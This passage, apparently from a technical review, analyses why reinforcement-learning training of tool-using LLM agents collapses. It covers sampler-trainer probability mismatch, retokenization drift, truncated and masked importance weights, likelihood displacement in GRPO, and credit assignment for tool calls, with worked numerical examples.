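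Sampling itself may account for part of the pattern. Suppose the training software gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.0001, while the sampler gives one 0.001 and the other 0.00001. The sampler will pick the first token 100 times as often as the second. The improbable tokens that appear in trajectories will therefore tend to be ones to which the sampler gives a higher probability than the training software does.

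### Tokens the model never sampled

Using tools can introduce another error between turns. In the Horner problem, the software has to decode the first response into text to find the Python function. It may then add the interpreter's error message to that text and encode the whole conversation again for the second turn. But several token sequences can correspond to the same text, so the encoder may produce a different sequence from the one the model generated.

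For example, the policy might sample "hello" as two tokens, "he" and "llo", while the encoder always produces one token. The training software would then adjust the probability of a token that the policy never sampled. It would also compute the probabilities of later tokens from a different input than the one the policy received when it sampled them.

Tool calls make such changes more likely. Software often parses a call into its name and arguments, then writes it out again with different spacing or argument order. Chat templates can alter the text too. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe templates that remove the reasoning before the latest user message. In their agent's software, this removal happens after every tool result.

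*Token-In, Token-Out Done Right* (2026), an article published on Hugging Face, describes the symptoms of this fault. Single-turn training looks healthy, but after tools are added the loss sometimes spikes, and the run may eventually stop because two arrays have different lengths. The fault can also stay hidden if the training software computes both the old and new probabilities from the re-encoded text. The importance ratio can then look normal because both probabilities are for the same wrong tokens.

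The article's rule is "never re-encode tokens you've decoded". The software keeps the sampled tokens in a running list and decodes a copy only to find tool calls. It then encodes the tool's output and appends the resulting tokens to the list.

Tool output still needs the markers that the chat template puts around it. To find them, the software encodes a dummy conversation with and without a tool result and keeps the difference. This works only if adding a tool result leaves everything before it unchanged. The Hugging Face article tested 19 model families, and 18 passed. The original Qwen3 template failed because it inserts an empty reasoning block before a tool call only when that call is the last message, so adding a result removes the block. Changing one line of the template fixes this.

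Older chat interfaces made the rule hard to follow because they returned only text. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* explains that agent frameworks preferred these interfaces because they also handled roles and tool calls, and describes an option that returns token numbers along with the text. *ProRL Agent* (2026) uses token numbers as the official record throughout training and keeps the sampler's log probabilities with them.

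Keeping the tokens is not enough if an agent rewrites its own history. Many coding agents replace a long exchange with a short summary when they run out of space. The model then bases its next response on the summary instead of the original exchange, so it would be wrong to join that response and the original exchange into one trajectory. The Hugging Face article recommends treating everything up to the last rewrite as the prompt and training only on what comes after. In a long task with regular summaries, this may leave a few hundred tokens to train on out of tens of thousands.

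*Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) suggests merging calls only where the combined sequence preserves the prompt the model read. It also discusses arranging calls that begin with the same text as a tree, which avoids repeating computation but requires considerable changes to the training software.

### Small gaps over long trajectories

Small errors can compound over a long trajectory. If the training software gives each token a probability 0.1 per cent higher than the sampler does, then over 10,000 tokens the ratio becomes

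$$1.001^{10{,}000} \approx 22{,}000$$

This is the extreme case in which every error has the same sign. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, they mostly cancel, and the typical ratio is only about 1.1. Yang and colleagues write that discrepancies in their agent accumulate over roughly 10,000 trained tokens instead of cancelling. Before they corrected the gap between the two programs, it averaged 0.021 in log probability. Even if errors of that size were independent, the ratio for a whole trajectory would typically be off by a factor of about 8.

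The optimiser uses a simplified objective to predict how much an update will raise the expected reward, and such differences can make that prediction inaccurate. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives upper limits on the prediction error for a response of $T$ tokens. The error at each position depends on how differently the two policies choose the next token and on how much the inputs they typically reach already differ.

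If the drift can grow in proportion to the number of earlier tokens, adding up the positions gives a limit that grows with $T^2$. A tighter argument lets the drift grow only with the square root of that number, which gives $T^{3/2}$. A third argument uses a single measure of drift for the whole sequence, so the limit grows with $T$ for a given amount of total drift. They calculate each limit for 4,096 tokens:

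| Limit | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | $T(T-1)\,\delta$ | 1,677 |
| Pinsker-Marginal | $\tfrac{4}{3}\,T^{3/2}\,\delta$ | 35.0 |
| Mixed | $2T\sqrt{\delta D}$ | 8.2 |

Here $\delta$ is the largest KL divergence at any single position (0.0001 in the example), and $D$ is the expected total over the sequence (0.01). Also using a second measure of distance reduces the best value to 4.1.

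The largest possible reward in this calculation is 1, so even a limit of 4.1 does not guarantee that an update will help. This makes the bounds vacuous in Li and colleagues' own example, although they call them non-vacuous. The results are more useful for showing how the worst case depends on length.

In these formulas, $T$ counts the tokens the model writes, not turns, so ten responses of 400 tokens have the same $T$ as one response of 4,000. Environment feedback does not add to $T$ directly, because neither version of the policy chooses those tokens. In this theory, extra turns matter only if they make the model write more or widen the gap at individual tokens.

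### Truncated weights and masked trajectories

The simplest correction multiplies each token's contribution to the loss by the mismatch ratio $k$, so a token that the sampler picks too often counts for less. On average, this corrects for how often the sampler picks each token. But the sampler may also have reached an input that the training software's version of the policy would seldom reach, and the ratio does not correct for that.

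The exact ratio is also very noisy when a few displacements are large. In a mixture-of-experts model after reinforcement learning, Yu and colleagues found that the average of $e^{\varepsilon}$ was 7, but the average of its square was 9.2 million. Even after they accounted for the factor $1-p$, their upper bound on the gradient's variance was more than twenty times higher with exact correction than with no correction.

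Truncated importance sampling, which Yao and colleagues introduced for this problem, caps $k$ at a fixed value. This reduces the noise but leaves some of the error uncorrected. Yu and colleagues instead use a cap of $1 + \lambda(1-p)$, where $\lambda$ is a constant, so the cap is lower for likely tokens. Their method had the highest average score over five mathematics tests on all three mixture-of-experts models they tried. Without a minimum value for $1-p$, the method reacts to rounding errors on nearly certain tokens, and its average score in one comparison fell from 34.8 to 29.0 per cent.

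Another approach corrects the whole trajectory by multiplying its token ratios. Li and Liu (2025) show that this removes the bias, whereas token-by-token correction can leave a bias that grows with $T^2$. But the product's variance can grow exponentially. If each token's ratio typically differs from 1 by about 3 per cent, the bound on the variance over 10,000 tokens contains the same factor of 22,000 as above.

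In practice, developers either limit the product or discard the trajectory when the product is too large. According to Lu, discarding worked better in the ByteDance experiments. It stabilised training and raised performance above the peak that earlier runs had reached before collapsing. However, this method may remove a lot of data. With a limit of 2 and a consistent gap of 0.1 per cent per token, every trajectory longer than about 700 tokens would exceed the limit.

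Taking the geometric mean avoids this problem. For a trajectory of $T$ tokens with ratios $k_1$ to $k_T$, it is

$$(k_1 k_2 \cdots k_T)^{1/T}$$

In the example with 10,000 tokens, the product is 22,000 but the geometric mean is only 1.001, so a long trajectory with small errors passes. However, a trajectory with a single very large error also passes, because one ratio of 1,000 among 9,999 ratios of 1 raises the geometric mean to just 1.0007.

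DeepSeek-V3.2 uses a similar length-adjusted average but discards a trajectory only if its advantage is also negative. Lu argues that a successful trajectory gives a useful direction even when it is off-policy, while an off-policy failure may add harmful noise.

Trust Region Masking instead discards a whole trajectory if the KL divergence between the two full sets of next-token probabilities exceeds a threshold at any position. Li and colleagues argue that masking only the tokens over the threshold is not enough, because all the later tokens depend on them. Their example is a routing change that moves a token's probability from 0.9 in the sampler to 0.001 in training. They give the ratio as 900, but by their own definition it would be about 1/900. A ratio of 900 would need the reverse change, which should be far rarer because the sampler would pick the token only once in a thousand tries.

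The experiments tested the method on single-turn mathematics with Qwen3-8B-Base. Runs that limited the maximum divergence to 0.05, or the average divergence to 0.001, stayed stable and kept improving. Training failed when either limit was doubled, but it worked when both doubled limits were applied together. This fits the weakness of the geometric mean, since a limit on the average misses a single extreme token and a limit on the maximum misses many moderate ones. The 0.05 limit is 500 times the divergence in the worked example, so the success of these runs is an empirical result that the bounds do not guarantee.

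Masking by the worst token also discards long trajectories more often than short ones. If one token in 10,000 exceeds the threshold, the method discards about 10 per cent of trajectories with 1,000 policy tokens and 63 per cent of those with 10,000. An agent trained this way might learn mainly from its shorter attempts. Li and colleagues recommend checking that at least 70 per cent of trajectories pass, and propose versions that adjust for length.

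### Removing the disagreement at its source

In mixture-of-experts models, routing replay prevents the sampler and the training software from choosing different experts for the same token. The sampler records which experts it used for each token, and the training software reuses them. Yang and colleagues combined this with keeping the sampled tokens in T1, which can take more than 300 turns on a task. The two changes reduced the average gap in log probability between the sampler and the training software from 0.021 to 0.013, and no tokens in the loss differed from those the model had sampled.

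The remaining gap includes numerical differences and the effect of sampling with weights that are one update old. Training with PPO still raised T1's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 49.4 to 64.0 per cent. T1 is far larger than most models in public studies of collapse, and its training also used a reward based on the number of checks passed, so the improvement does not show how much the two fixes contributed to stability.

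Matching the number format removes another part of the gap. LMSYS used FP8 for both sampling and training, which effectively eliminated the inconsistency from quantisation (rounding numbers to a coarser format). Other groups have replaced BF16 with FP16, which keeps more significant digits. The VeXact study cites two reports that this helped, but in *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that it did not prevent collapse in their experiments.

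The developers of KAT-Coder, a coding agent, see random noise as the main problem in mixture-of-experts models. Lu reports that the variance of their inference engine's probabilities was about 100 times larger for these models than for dense ones. They had the engine compute each probability eight times and used the average as the old policy's probability. With this method, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters kept improving, while the two standard ways of obtaining the old policy's probability led to crashes within 80 steps.

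Engineers can also make the two programs agree to the last bit, which requires using the same kernels in both and fixing the order of every addition. Lu describes an early version by the developers of vLLM that learned faster and reached higher rewards but ran about 2.4 times slower.

### Whether the mismatch causes the collapse

VeXact gives exactly the same probabilities as the training framework FSDP, which made a direct test possible. The VeXact study compared VeXact with vLLM using the same algorithm and data. The first experiments used REINFORCE with one update per batch, so there was no clipping or reuse of old data.

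With Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the vLLM run improved until about step 280. Its training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its validation score on the 2024 AIME fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and a validation score of 0.534. A dense model with 1.7 billion parameters was also much more stable with VeXact.

The study then trained the smaller model with GRPO, which needs a probability under the old policy. The training software can recompute that probability or use the value the sampler recorded. Both methods failed with vLLM. With recomputation, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 in the first 650 steps, recovered partly, and dropped almost to zero after step 1,665. With recorded values, the reward fell to about 0.4 and stayed above zero. With VeXact, the reward remained near 0.93, and runs with two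 other random seeds gave the same result.

Recomputation fails because it hides the disagreement between the sampling and training software. Both probabilities in the importance ratio come from the training software, so the ratio doesn't measure how far the sampler's probabilities differ from them. During the first 700 steps, the usual estimates of KL divergence stayed nearly flat while the reward was already falling.

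Using the sampler's values corrects the denominator, but the optimiser still improves the training software's version of the policy, and some of that improvement may not carry over to the sampler. In a small test, an update moved the probabilities of 17.3 per cent of tokens in the wrong direction with vLLM, and none with VeXact. The zero for VeXact is surprising because Yang, Luo and colleagues found that ordinary updates often move tokens the wrong way, though the two tests may have counted different things.

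*AgentOmnia* (2026) reports more favourably on the same choice. Its developers at Huawei trained an agent based on Qwen3-30B-A3B with the sampler's recorded values and routing replay, and they write that using those values preserved stability. Routing replay may explain the difference, or their run may have been too short for the decline to appear.

The VeXact experiments are the best evidence that mismatch alone can cause a collapse. They also suggest that exact agreement is not always necessary, since truncating the token weights and discarding the trajectories with the largest total mismatch kept a vLLM run close to the VeXact result.

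Zhang and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the source of the mismatch. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics, and both the mismatch and the loss of accuracy appeared around step 300. The software did not change during the run, so a fixed amount of rounding noise could not explain the timing. They suppressed the mismatch by reducing the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, from 0.000001 to 0.0000001.

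Their measure of mismatch adds up the differences over a whole response, so it tends to rise with length. Longer responses do not explain the timing either, because responses had already tripled in length around step 100. They hypothesize that training eventually moves the weights into a region where small numerical errors have larger effects.

A very low learning rate from the start would waste time, so one method lowers the rate only after a sudden rise in response length, from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000, which serves as an early warning. The learning rate starts to halve after 1.8 times the number of steps that this rise took to appear, and it keeps halving at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its original value. On models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, this kept the gradient norm and the mismatch low and improved the best validation score. The factor of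 1.8 comes from observation, and an agent's responses may grow for other reasons, such as a new kind of task.

Of the methods that Zhang and colleagues tried, only truncating individual token weights prevented collapse. Most of the others, including corrections for whole sequences, delayed collapse but then failed more completely than the uncorrected run. The ByteDance study, which shared three researchers with this one, had instead favoured discarding whole trajectories. It trained a larger model with tools over several turns, while Zhang and colleagues trained a smaller one on single responses, so the best correction may depend on the task.

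The two explanations are compatible. Rounding and routing differences create the initial error, and training can then make the model more sensitive to it. The VeXact runs avoided collapse by removing the error, and the lower learning rate may have prevented collapse by limiting how sensitive the model became.

The measurements by Yu and colleagues rule out the explanation that the mismatch grows only because the policy becomes less certain. If the displacement $\varepsilon$ stays the same, a less certain policy gives more tokens low probabilities, which makes the ratios less accurate. But in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the lower learning rate kept entropy higher and the mismatch still fell, so the displacements must have been smaller, or large ones less common.

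All three sets of experiments used single responses to mathematics problems. The ByteDance runs involved tools and several turns but included no comparison with a sampler that exactly matched the training software. Xue and colleagues compared single-turn and multi-turn training. Repeating their comparison with a sampler like VeXact would show how much of the extra instability in multi-turn training remains when the sampling and training software agree.

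## How failed trajectories penalise correct turns

GRPO gives every turn in a trajectory the same advantage, so it makes a correct first search less likely whenever a later turn makes the answer wrong. Researchers have offered two detailed accounts of how this could lead to collapse. In December 2025, Deng and colleagues argued that penalising failed trajectories also makes similar successful ones less likely. In November 2026, *When Credit Turns Against Tools* showed that the penalties on tool calls can outweigh the rewards for them even when most trajectories succeed.

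### One reward for every turn

Deng and colleagues give an example from late in one of their runs. In two trajectories, the model has to name the winner of the 2015 grand final of the NRL, an Australian rugby league competition. It sends almost the same query in both and receives almost the same passages. In the first, it answers "North Queensland Cowboys" and gets the reward. In the second, it answers "North Queensland" and gets nothing, because the reward requires an exact match. GRPO then makes the first query more likely and the second less likely, although both found the answer.

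*TRACE* (2026) describes five failed search trajectories in which the agent had found enough information to answer, then lost the answer after one more tool call. It tracks this by measuring the probability that a frozen reference model assigns to the correct answer after each tool result. The examples show that the problem occurs, but not how often. *ProCAP* (2026) notes the opposite error, in which harmful turns in a successful trajectory are rewarded.

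Xue and colleagues connect the problem to unlikely tokens, which are more common in later turns. A trajectory that begins with sound reasoning and ends in nonsense receives the same negative advantage throughout. They argue that this teaches the policy to avoid extra turns and answer in a single response.

SimpleTIR reports an experiment that stopped generation at the first void turn but kept the trajectory in the update. This removed any nonsense that would have followed the void turn, but still penalised the turns before it. The best score on the 2024 AIME was 26.1 per cent, compared with 20.8 for plain multi-turn training and 50.5 when trajectories with void turns were excluded from the update. This fits the paper's argument that penalising correct early turns harms training. However, the void turn's own tokens also stayed in the loss, so misplaced blame may not explain the whole difference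 between 26.1 and 50.5.

Within a group, credit from successful trajectories partly offsets misplaced penalties. Suppose four trajectories earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure has −0.58. If all four begin with an identical search, the advantages on its tokens sum to about zero (1.73 − 3 × 0.58). If only the success and one failure share the search, the sum is +1.15. A search that improves the chance of success is therefore reinforced on average, even though some trajectories that contain it fail.

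*TAPO* (2026) calls the penalty on useful tool calls an estimation bias. Its formula splits the value of a call into the average advantage when the trajectory succeeds and the average when it fails, weighted by the probability of each outcome. A failed trajectory contributes only to the second average, but successful trajectories with the same call contribute to the first, so over many samples the penalty is noise rather than bias. The noise can still be large when few trajectories share the same call. Deng and colleagues sampled only five responses per question, and two attempts seldom contain identically worded queries.

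### Why a correct response can become less likely

Lazy likelihood displacement occurs when training that should make a correct response more likely barely raises its probability, or even lowers it. Several of the same researchers had defined it for single responses in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025). For an agent, Deng and colleagues add up the changes over all the responses in a correct trajectory:

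$$\sum_{k} \big( \ln \pi_{\text{after}}(l_k \mid q, l_0, f_0, \ldots, f_{k-1}) - \ln \pi_{\text{before}}(l_k \mid q, l_0, f_0, \ldots, f_{k-1}) \big) \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a small constant, which may be zero or negative. A value of zero includes only responses whose probability has not risen, and a small positive value also includes those whose probability has barely risen. Environment feedback appears in the conditions but contributes no term of its own.

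According to the theorem, failed responses penalise correct ones if the failed responses are improbable under the policy and resemble the correct ones in the model's internal representation.

The network's last layer shows why. This layer multiplies a vector $h$, which summarises the text so far, by a matrix of weights to produce the logits. Suppose an update trains on a token $y'$ with advantage $\hat{A}'$, in a context with summary $h'$. To a first approximation, it changes the log probability of another token $y$, in a context with summary $h$, by

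$$\Delta \ln \pi(y) \approx \eta\, \hat{A}'\, \langle e_y - \pi,\; e_{y'} - \pi' \rangle\, \langle h, h' \rangle$$

- $\eta$ is the learning rate.
- $\langle\ ,\ \rangle$ is the inner product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results.
- $e_y$ is a vector with 1 at token $y$ and 0 elsewhere.
- $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are the policy's probabilities in the two contexts.

The inner product $\langle h, h' \rangle$ is large when the contexts are similar, as they are for two attempts at the same question with the same search results. The other inner product depends on the tokens, and equals the squared length of $e_y - \pi$ when a correct and a failed response contain the same token in the same context. If the remaining probability is spread thinly over many other tokens, this squared length is about 0.01 for a token with probability 0.9 and 0.81 for a token with probability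 0.1. A penalty on a shared token therefore does about 81 times as much damage when the policy gives the token probability 0.1 as when it gives it 0.9.

Penalties are useful where the responses differ. If the policy gives the right next token a probability of 0.5 and the wrong one 0.4, the inner product is about −0.49, so penalising the wrong token makes the right one more likely. The effect can reverse when both tokens are improbable. If a third token has probability 0.9 and the other two have 0.05 each, the inner product is about +0.72. Penalising the wrong token then moves most of the probability it loses to the third token and makes the right token less likely too.

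The theorem adds up these effects over all pairs of tokens. A correct response loses probability when the harm from failed responses exceeds the help from other successful ones. Deng and colleagues prove this by treating each turn as a single response to everything before it. The proof is therefore not specific to tools, which change only the contexts and the probabilities.

From the theorem they derive a self-reinforcing loop they call a death spiral. Penalties make both correct and failed responses less likely. Failed responses do more damage once they are improbable, so correct responses then lose probability faster. Their formal definition describes a run in which this happens but does not prove that it must. A batch with enough successful trajectories could stop the loop.

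Failed responses can also hinder the learning of correct ones outside agent training, as *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) found by comparing ordinary GRPO with a version that ignored every failed response. The paper advises against ignoring all failed responses, because they may help exploration, and recommends looking for the harmful tokens within them.

### The course of a collapse in search agents

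Deng and colleagues tracked the likelihood of correct responses while training search agents with GRPO, and divided the runs into three phases. Early on, the likelihood stayed almost constant while the reward rose. Between about steps 60 and 120, the likelihood declined slowly, but the reward kept rising and the gradient norm remained stable. After about step 120, the likelihood dropped sharply and the gradient norm rose until it exploded. The reward had begun to fall slightly before the explosion.

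Large gradients therefore cannot have started this decline. Likelihood could also serve as an early warning, since it was already falling while the reward looked healthy.

However, a falling likelihood is not always harmful. A policy that learns several good ways to phrase a search must give each a lower probability. The slow decline between steps 60 and 120, when the reward was still improving, might partly reflect this variety. Entropy rose over the same period, which fits this explanation but also fits a harmful decline.

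A more direct experiment used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the first 50 training questions from Natural Questions. The researchers sampled eight responses per question and kept the questions that had both correct and failed responses. For each one, they made a single GRPO update, measured how much it changed the log probability of the correct responses, and then restored the original weights. Between steps 120 and 140, the update lowered the average log probability of these responses for more than half of the questions. Changes in phrasing cannot explain the drop, because the researchers scored the same responses before and after the update.

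The researchers also measured how many failed trajectories began with a correct search, counting the first search as correct if it retrieved the same documents as a successful trajectory. The share rose to about 50 per cent near training step 110 and about 60 per cent by step 140. This measure is indirect, because a successful trajectory may have relied on the model's memory rather than the documents. Still, it shows that late in training many penalties fell on searches as good as those in successful trajectories.

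Penalties for mistakes in later turns can also explain why the likelihood of the first action fell faster than that of the second. As the policy improves, more failed trajectories start with a good search, so more of the penalty falls on searches that the policy should keep.

In another example, the policy was asked for the main character of the children's book *Green Eggs and Ham*. It wrote a long passage of unrelated words before it searched, then gave a wrong answer. A successful attempt needed one short thought and one search. The failed trajectory contained many more tokens, all penalised and many improbable, so it could have a large effect on the update.

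Training collapsed within 300 steps on all four models tested, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Entropy rose while response length and the frequency of valid searches stayed nearly constant, so longer trajectories probably did not cause the rise.

### A penalty for losing likelihood

The proposed remedy, LLDS, adds a penalty when an update makes a response less likely than it was under the policy that sampled it. For each token, let $\Delta$ be the old log probability minus the current one, so a positive value means that the token has become less likely. The penalty for one turn is

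$$\mathbb{1}\Big[\sum_t \Delta_t > 0\Big] \sum_t \max(0, \Delta_t)$$

where the first factor is 1 if the turn as a whole has become less likely and 0 otherwise. If three tokens have values of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2, the sum is 0.2 and the penalty is 0.4. If the last value is −0.5, the turn has become more likely overall and the penalty is zero.

LLDS averages this over the policy's tokens, multiplies it by a weight $\lambda$ and adds it to the loss. The penalty applies only to trajectories with an advantage of zero or more, so failed trajectories can still lose probability. It is also zero during the first update on each batch, because the current and old policies are still identical. Deng and colleagues split each batch in two, so the penalty could have affected only the second half.

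They tested different weights on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. With a weight of 0, training collapsed near step 200. A weight of 0.01 delayed collapse to about step 220, and with a weight of 0.2 the run stayed stable for all 500 steps in the published plot. LLDS also kept the other three models from collapsing. The table gives the average accuracy over seven question-answering tests:

| Starting model | GRPO | PPO | GRPO with LLDS |
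|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B base | 31.2% | 30.3% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B instruction-tuned | 33.6% | 32.5% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 35.0% | 43.1% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B instruction-tuned | 39.6% | 38.5% | 48.3% |

The GRPO and PPO scores come from the original Search-R1 report. The GRPO scores are the best results before collapse, which makes the comparison fairer than using the collapsed models. GRPO may still be able to score higher, since Xu and colleagues reached 43.3 per cent with it on a 7-billion-parameter model when they rebuilt Search-R1 with a different prompt. LLDS would improve on that result by about five percentage points.

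The 3-billion-parameter base model did not learn to search more than once per question, with or without LLDS. A variant of LLDS that penalises lost likelihood less heavily on answer tokens raised the average number of searches above two and accuracy to 44.0 per cent. Preserving likelihood was therefore enough to prevent collapse, but not to teach this model to use several turns.

The experiments with different weights are good evidence that keeping the likelihood of successful responses from falling prevents collapse in these search agents. They are weaker evidence that displacement was the original cause, because LLDS also keeps the policy close to the one that sampled the data, and the experiments don't compare it with an equally strong general penalty. The agents were trained to answer questions in at most three turns, so it is unclear whether the results extend to code or to longer tasks.

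In *Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code*, a separate group, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), arrived at almost the same penalty from a different explanation. They also trained Search-R1 with GRPO, and saw importance ratios stay near 1 for a while and then fall sharply. The gradient is proportional to the ratio, so at a ratio of 0.01, a success with an advantage of +1.73 counts as if its advantage were about 0.017. They argue that the gradients from successful trajectories then become too weak to restore the probabilities of their own tokens.

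Ratios return to 1 with each new batch, so the weakening can last for only a few updates, although this failure has been described as irreversible. It would last only if the policy stopped sampling the good actions altogether.

The proposed remedy, SAPO, adds $0.1 \ln \rho$ to the objective for tokens that have a positive advantage and a ratio $\rho$ below 1. Since $\ln \rho$ equals $-\Delta$, SAPO and LLDS penalise a token in the same way. They differ mainly in their weights and in LLDS's check on the whole turn. On the instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter model, their average scores were 44.2 and 44.1 per cent. The penalty's success therefore cannot show which explanation is right.

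### When penalties on tool calls outweigh rewards

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* examines only the tokens that form tool calls and adds up their advantages. It studies the version of GRPO that counts each reward once per turn when it computes the mean and standard deviation. In a group with both correct and wrong trajectories, the sum is

$$\sum_i x_i \hat{A}_i = M \sigma\, (\bar{x}^+ - \bar{x}^-)$$

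- $x_i$ is the number of tool-call tokens in trajectory $i$.
- $M$ is the total number of turns in the group.
- $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, counted once per turn.
- $\bar{x}^+$ and $\bar{x}^-$ are the average numbers of tool-call tokens per turn in correct and wrong trajectories.

The paper also divides by the total number of tokens, which does not change the sign.

Suppose three correct trajectories have two turns each, with 10 tool-call tokens per turn, and one wrong trajectory has four turns, with 20 per turn. Six turns have a reward of 1 and four have a reward of 0, so the mean over turns is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49. Each turn's advantage is +0.82 in the correct trajectories and −1.22 in the wrong one. Summed over tool-call tokens, the advantages come to +49 for the 60 tokens in the correct trajectories and −98 for the 80 in the wrong one. The total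 is −49, although three of the four trajectories succeeded. The formula gives the same result: 10 × 0.49 × (10 − 20) = −49.

If the tokens are spread evenly over the turns, all of this negative credit comes from turns three and four. In each of the first two turns, the three correct trajectories together contribute +24.5 and the wrong one contributes −24.5, so they cancel. Only the wrong trajectory has a third and fourth turn, so nothing offsets the penalty there.

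Ordinary GRPO counts each reward once per trajectory, which gives advantages of +0.58 and −1.73 and a sum of about −104. If every token has equal weight, the sum's sign depends on the number of tool-call tokens per trajectory, so wrong trajectories can produce negative credit just by having more turns. If the wrong trajectory used only 10 tool-call tokens per turn, the sum would be zero under the turn-based version but −35 under ordinary GRPO.

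The paper measured this in a run that trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics with a Python interpreter. Validation accuracy peaked at 39.0 per cent at step 200 and fell to 26.6 per cent by step 500, below the 35 per cent of a reference model without tools. The summed credit on tool calls was negative in 404 of the 500 batches. The average gap in tool-call tokens per turn between correct and wrong trajectories also widened, from 24 before the peak to 122 after it.

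The gap was already negative in 173 of the first 200 batches, while accuracy was still rising. Its growth after step 200 could be a cause of the decline or a result of it, since a policy that writes worse code needs more attempts.

Tool calls also need not become rarer when the sum is negative. If every token the policy might pick at a position receives the same penalty, the penalty has no effect when averaged over many samples, because the probabilities there must still sum to 1. The penalty matters more for the token that opens a tool call, since a trajectory that answers directly does not receive it there. In this run, the share of trajectories that used a tool rose slightly after step 200, from 68 to 72 per cent, while the share of calls that ran successfully fell from 69 to 48 per cent. The success rate may have fallen because penalising the calls in a small sample moves probability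 to other calls, which may be worse, but the paper does not test this.

### Long trajectories and retries

Much of the negative credit arose because the software pooled all the tokens in a batch before averaging, which gave long trajectories more influence than short ones. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* recalculated the credit for the same batches, averaging within each trajectory first. The share of batches with negative credit fell from 80.8 per cent to 8.2 per cent. In 73.6 per cent of batches, pooling had turned positive credit negative.

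This suggests giving every trajectory equal weight as a simple remedy, but none of the published experiments changes only that. They do include Dr. GRPO, which divides the loss by a constant and does not divide advantages by the standard deviation. It scored 29.0 per cent over six mathematics tests, against 28.6 for the standard method, but dividing by a constant still gives long trajectories more influence. The collapsed run by Xue and colleagues does not show whether equal weighting helps either, because their published formula averages within each trajectory but, according to *When Credit Turns Against Tools*, their released code pools the tokens.

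Retries make wrong trajectories longer. In evaluations at step 500, the model called a tool again in the next turn 89.4 per cent of the time after its first call failed, but 11.9 per cent after it succeeded. The median length of the text after the first tool turn was 2,048 tokens following a failure and 107 following a success. Retries were also more common in wrong trajectories for all four models tested on mathematics. With Qwen2.5-3B, for example, the rate was 61 per cent, compared with 36 per cent in correct trajectories.

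If the final answer is wrong, every retry receives the same negative advantage as the call that failed, even if the retry ran correctly. In the Horner problem, the policy wrote a working function after receiving an error message. If it had then copied the result incorrectly into its answer, GRPO would have penalised the repair as much as the copying error.

### The TACA remedy

The proposed remedy, Transition-Aware Credit Assignment (TACA), has three parts. One of them, Advantage Projection, applies when the advantages of all tool-call tokens in a group have a negative sum. It adds the same amount to each token's advantage to bring the sum up to zero. In the example with a sum of −49 over 140 tokens, it adds 0.35 to each. Calls in correct trajectories then have an advantage of +1.17 and calls in the wrong one have −0.87, so wrong trajectories are still penalised.

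For each question, Decision Contrast compares the average reward of trajectories that used a tool with that of trajectories that answered directly. If the tool trajectories have the higher average, it raises the advantage of the token that opens a tool call and lowers that of the token that opens a direct answer, and it does the reverse if they have the lower average. The adjustment shrinks when either kind of trajectory is rare. Supervised Replay stores tool calls from successful trajectories and trains the policy to reproduce them in their original contexts.

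TACA raised average accuracy on six mathematics tests from 28.6 to 33.2 per cent for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 42.6 to 46.0 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. Outside mathematics, it raised the 1.5B model's average score on TACO, a set of programming problems, from 42.0 to 53.7, and the model's success rate in WebShop from 56.8 to 67.2 per cent.

In training Qwen2.5-1.5B, the full method improved on the standard method by 4.6 percentage points, and removing any one part reduced that gain by 2.7 to 3.0 points. Without Advantage Projection, the other two parts still gave a gain of 1.6 points. The experiments do not test Advantage Projection alone, so they do not show how much correcting the negative credit would help by itself.

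The results also do not show whether TACA prevents the decline that motivated it. That decline began after step 200 in a 3-billion-parameter model, but the training curves for TACA cover only the first 100 steps of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The comparison is with ReTool, which soon stopped using tools almost entirely. Over those 100 steps, 1.5 per cent of ReTool's trajectories used a tool, compared with 76 per cent of TACA's. Training accuracy was nearly the same, at 49 and 48 per cent, so reward curves alone would not have revealed that ReTool had almost stopped using tools. All the TACA results come from a single random seed.

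### Whether this explains PPO's stability

Deng and colleagues argue that earlier explanations, such as unlikely tokens and training-inference mismatch, do not explain why PPO is more stable than GRPO. The objection is reasonable because both methods use the same importance ratio and clipping. But Deng and colleagues did not train a model with PPO themselves, and they rely on earlier reports that it is more stable.

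Those reports are mixed. Wang and colleagues saw PPO collapse on Bandit and Sokoban, and Xu and colleagues made it collapse by changing the prompt or the reward. In the table of search results above, the best GRPO model scored higher than PPO in three of the four cases. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) cites 2024 work in which standard PPO with one reward per episode failed to learn effective multi-turn policies.

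Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, found PPO more robust than GRPO, which often collapsed abruptly when they trained Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on WebShop and Sokoban. They attribute this to PPO's critic, which can estimate that a turn has improved the agent's position even if the trajectory later fails. In their own version of PPO, the critic makes one estimate per turn, because they found that estimates for individual tokens become less accurate when tool output interrupts the text.

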